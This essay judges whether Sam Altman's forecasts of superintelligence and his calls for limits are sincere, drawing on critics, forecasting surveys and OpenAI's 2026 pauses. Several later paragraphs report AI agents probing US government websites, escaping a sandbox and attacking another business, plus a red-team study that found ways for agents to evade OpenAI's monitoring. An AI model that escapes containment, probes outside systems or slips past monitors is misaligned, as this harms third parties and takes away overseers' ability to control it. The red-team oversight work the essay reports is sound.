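Critics had accused Altman of exaggerating long before February 2026. *The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention that happened to come out on the day of the interview, sorted these critics into camps. Some, such as the writer Ed Zitron, regard the race to AGI as a con by the technology industry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that language models can't reach AGI without new ideas. The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that AI is powerful but expects institutions to adopt it slowly.

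Marcus has made the charge in the most personal terms. Futurism's *Gary's Jawed* reports that after Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, Marcus complained of "bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep" and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about the technology. When GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, Marcus wrote in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* that nobody believed Altman's "AGI is imminent" act any more.

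The suspicion goes beyond professional critics. Fortune (March 2025) reported that many researchers saw the AI companies' talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing spin. It also noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

The comparison with Theranos fails in an important way, because anyone can use OpenAI's models and mathematicians can read their proofs, while patients and investors couldn't easily check a Theranos blood test. Marcus's technical argument also looks weaker after 2026, when successors to the models he criticised solved problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for generations. But neither point supports a claim about how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take, because nobody can test such a claim yet.

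Altman has also tried to lower expectations when he could easily have encouraged hype. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he did so in January 2025, when rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. The day before Express Adda, he told the summit that "sometimes our best guesses are wrong". A commentary from early March 2026 (Fortune, 2026) repeats his complaint that, "looking at what's possible", things felt "surprisingly slow", and interprets it as an executive blaming the public for a loss of confidence that the industry had caused itself. Still, his use of the word "slow" suggests that he does not only promote speed.

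Some people with less commercial interest in AI expect even more drastic change. Shontell writes that a former Anthropic researcher helped set off the public alarm of September 2026 by predicting a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all of humanity by 2030. Beliefs like this are common among people who build AI, including some who have given up their jobs, so Altman very probably holds some version of them. Critics have a stronger case that he believes what he says too easily than that he doesn't believe it.

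### Four dated predictions

Altman's vaguer statements can't be scored, but he has attached years to several predictions.

| Prediction | When he made it | His hedge | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | January 2025 | "may" | Mostly missed, except in programming |
| Systems that can figure out novel insights arrive in 2026 | June 2025 | "likely" | Correct, with room to spare |
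| An intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 | October 2025 | "plausible" | Met by OpenAI's own definition |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world arrive in 2027 | June 2025 | "may" | Not yet due |

The first, as reprinted in RealClearBooks' *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025), was that agents might "materially change the output of companies". A couple of weeks later, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, gave more modest examples, such as filling in online forms and booking restaurants, and said there was "no question" that OpenAI would manage it. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport concludes that AI didn't do so. He argues that Altman meant "join the workforce" seriously, with managers assigning projects to an agent much as they would to an employee. Aaron Holmes's *A Reality Check on Agents*, for The Information,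 found that companies had pitched about seven types of agent for office work, but that the promise of truly autonomous agents remained unfulfilled.

The software developer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents", then noticed that this depended on how "agent" was defined. Willison (2025) explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, meant something one could hire like an employee or intern, and thought that would take about ten years. Altman narrowed his own wording within months. In June 2025 he wrote that the year had brought "agents that can do real cognitive work", and gave computer code as his example. That was true, but he had dropped his earlier claim about companies' output. Even at OpenAI, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked until the middle of 2026.

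His prediction about novel insights turned out far better and was, if anything, too conservative. A cautious reader could have counted the Erdős disproof in May as enough to confirm it, and by the end of November AI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The intern forecast is harder to score. In the October 2025 livestream, quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Altman called the goal "plausible" and described it as part of the "core thrust of our research program". This was a company's plan as much as a forecast. At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September he announced, "We now have an AI research intern," according to Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026). As Gear Live points out, a lot depends on the qualifiers in OpenAI's definition, which requires days of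 work, not months.

Altman has been good at forecasting what AI will be able to do within a year, particularly where a computer or an expert can check the answer, but bad at forecasting how soon companies will change because of it, as he admitted about entry-level office jobs. The New Delhi remark is about ability, which he forecasts better. But forecasting a year ahead, when he knows his company's plans, is much easier than forecasting several generations of future models. In his longest-range guess, from 2015, he put superhuman machine intelligence "decades away", and by 2026 he thought that much too slow.

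### Other people's forecasts

Altman's forecast was not unusual among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI, his term for something like AGI, "could come as early as 2026". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he largely stood by the view that AI would soon match Nobel laureates across many fields. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared with him and kept to his estimate of about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Hassabis had as much access to unreleased models as the other two but expected AGI clearly later, so people with that access disagree about the timing.

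These three are also not independent sources, because they read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and compete for the same investors. If the whole industry is overconfident, comparing its chief executives' forecasts won't reveal it.

People further from OpenAI mostly expect a longer wait. Karpathy had already left the company when he predicted that AGI would take about a decade. Fortune (2025) reports that he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, though he also thought ten years should count as very optimistic. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median answer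 of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming this happens this century.

Those dates are about two decades after Altman's, but much of the difference comes from the word "every". AI could transform science and still be worse than a very good barrister or head teacher at their jobs, and falling short in even one occupation would mean the panel's milestone had not been reached. Altman's "early" superintelligence does not have to meet that requirement. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which might have changed some members' forecasts. Even so, its forecast is hard to reconcile with a superintelligence that runs a large company better than any executive within a few years, because running a company is a mainly non-physical occupation.

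Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Both groups answered in August and largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap wasn't simply due to staff knowing more about existing products. The survey doesn't show whether staff knew what was coming next or whether Anthropic attracts people who already expect a great deal from AI and then gives them a financial stake in it.

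The staff look closer to the truth on this question. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later was an achievement of at least that rank. Altman overestimated agents, but outsiders have underestimated AI. Christiano, for example, thought it very unlikely that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. A reader could therefore reasonably move towards the insiders' view of what AI will be able to do in fields where results can be checked, while trusting the wider panel more on offices, courts and schools.

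### Whether his conduct fits his words

Someone who believed superintelligence was a few years away, and found this stressful, should behave differently from someone who only found it useful to say so, and Altman's proposals are the first behaviour to check. In his summit speech he called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, to coordinate oversight of AI and respond quickly as it changes (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*). He, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had suggested much the same in May 2023, when OpenAI's finances and models were very different. The idea therefore predates both the February funding round and any new alarm.

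On 6 April OpenAI published a policy blueprint for superintelligence. It proposed that companies report accidents and near misses to a shared database, as airlines do, so that rivals can learn from them. Other ideas included stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, new kinds of tax and wider access to computing power. One researcher involved said that during the months of drafting, many colleagues had gone from writing most of their code themselves to having AI write it, which made them feel the urgency. Most of the proposals required governments, employers or other industries to act and would have placed little burden on OpenAI, which presented them as early ideas for discussion.

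OpenAI later showed restraint that did delay its work and use computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an OpenAI post from 18 August, describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the attack on Hugging Face. It reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had slowed development of Astra earlier that month because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, a step its safety framework already required, though it released Astra less than four weeks later.

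In September Altman told Axios that "from here on" safety research would set the pace of progress. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models for a second time, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses. In November Altman and Brockman described the September pause as a response to an agent that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for training and testing, and said it came "at a real competitive cost". The setback can't have been crippling, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

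Altman's most expensive decision may have been to delay OpenAI's stock market listing. The company had been exploring a listing by late 2026, which would oblige Amazon to pay the rest of its $50 billion. In September he told Shontell that a listing was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027. He also said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to stop development. The delay is some evidence against the idea that he talks about risk only to raise money, though a company whose agents have just attacked another business might also struggle to get a good price for its shares.

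### The call for limits

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested perplexity as the common measure. OpenAI had published its models' perplexity scores eight days earlier. They also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

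Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for wishing that someone would slow AI down when he runs one of the biggest AI companies. OpenAI answers that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to less careful rivals. That is a real problem, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI's failure to name a score at which it would stop. OpenAI could have made stopping conditional on its main competitors stopping too, and it would have lost nothing if they refused.

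Amodei was more specific on the same day. He said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is shorter than the 60 days he had called for earlier, but outsiders can at least ask whether Anthropic keeps to it.

A week later, on the a16z podcast, Altman said his confidence that "full RSI" (complete recursive self-improvement) would go well for people was "not super-high". He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, and called this hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist", Sanders reports. He also said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. This is more modest than his position in February. The limits would also change his February forecast, because if governments adopted them, superintelligence might not arrive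 until long after it became technically possible.

Altman may be sincerely alarmed, or he may be positioning OpenAI as the responsible company while it keeps building at full speed, and these two readings lead to different predictions.

| | If he is sincerely alarmed | If he is positioning OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Some come before an accident and last long enough to hurt | They follow bad publicity and end quickly | Both training pauses followed incidents, though the slowdown on Astra did not |
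| Proposals | They bind OpenAI, with a number and an inspector | They leave OpenAI free to carry on | No number, inspector or penalty |
| Money | He gives some up for safety | Caution never delays fundraising | The spring round went ahead, but he put off the listing |
| Private access | He lets outsiders look for faults | Outsiders see only what OpenAI selects | METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring for three weeks and published the gaps |

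The last row is stronger evidence of sincerity than any of his speeches. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, which a company concerned only with its image would not have wanted published. The proposals are evidence against sincerity, but weaker evidence than the critics suggest, because a sincere person might also be vague. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026) reports that in September Altman spoke of a "narrow middle path" that avoids both reckless haste and concentrated power. A regulator strong enough to stop every AI company would hold a great deal of power, and Altman may not know how to set limits without creating such a regulator.

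Altman probably believes what he says about the danger, but acts on it mainly when an incident or an earlier commitment forces him to. That makes it less likely that he would have predicted a faster takeoff without expecting one. It does little to show that he was right, since an alarmed person can misjudge speed as badly as a salesman can. The first threshold on perplexity will be a better test of his motives than anything he said in 2026. If OpenAI names a score and stops there while its next model is ready to train, it will be hard to argue that his remarks were positioning. Downes was right if every proposed limit is just above the model OpenAI is about to release.
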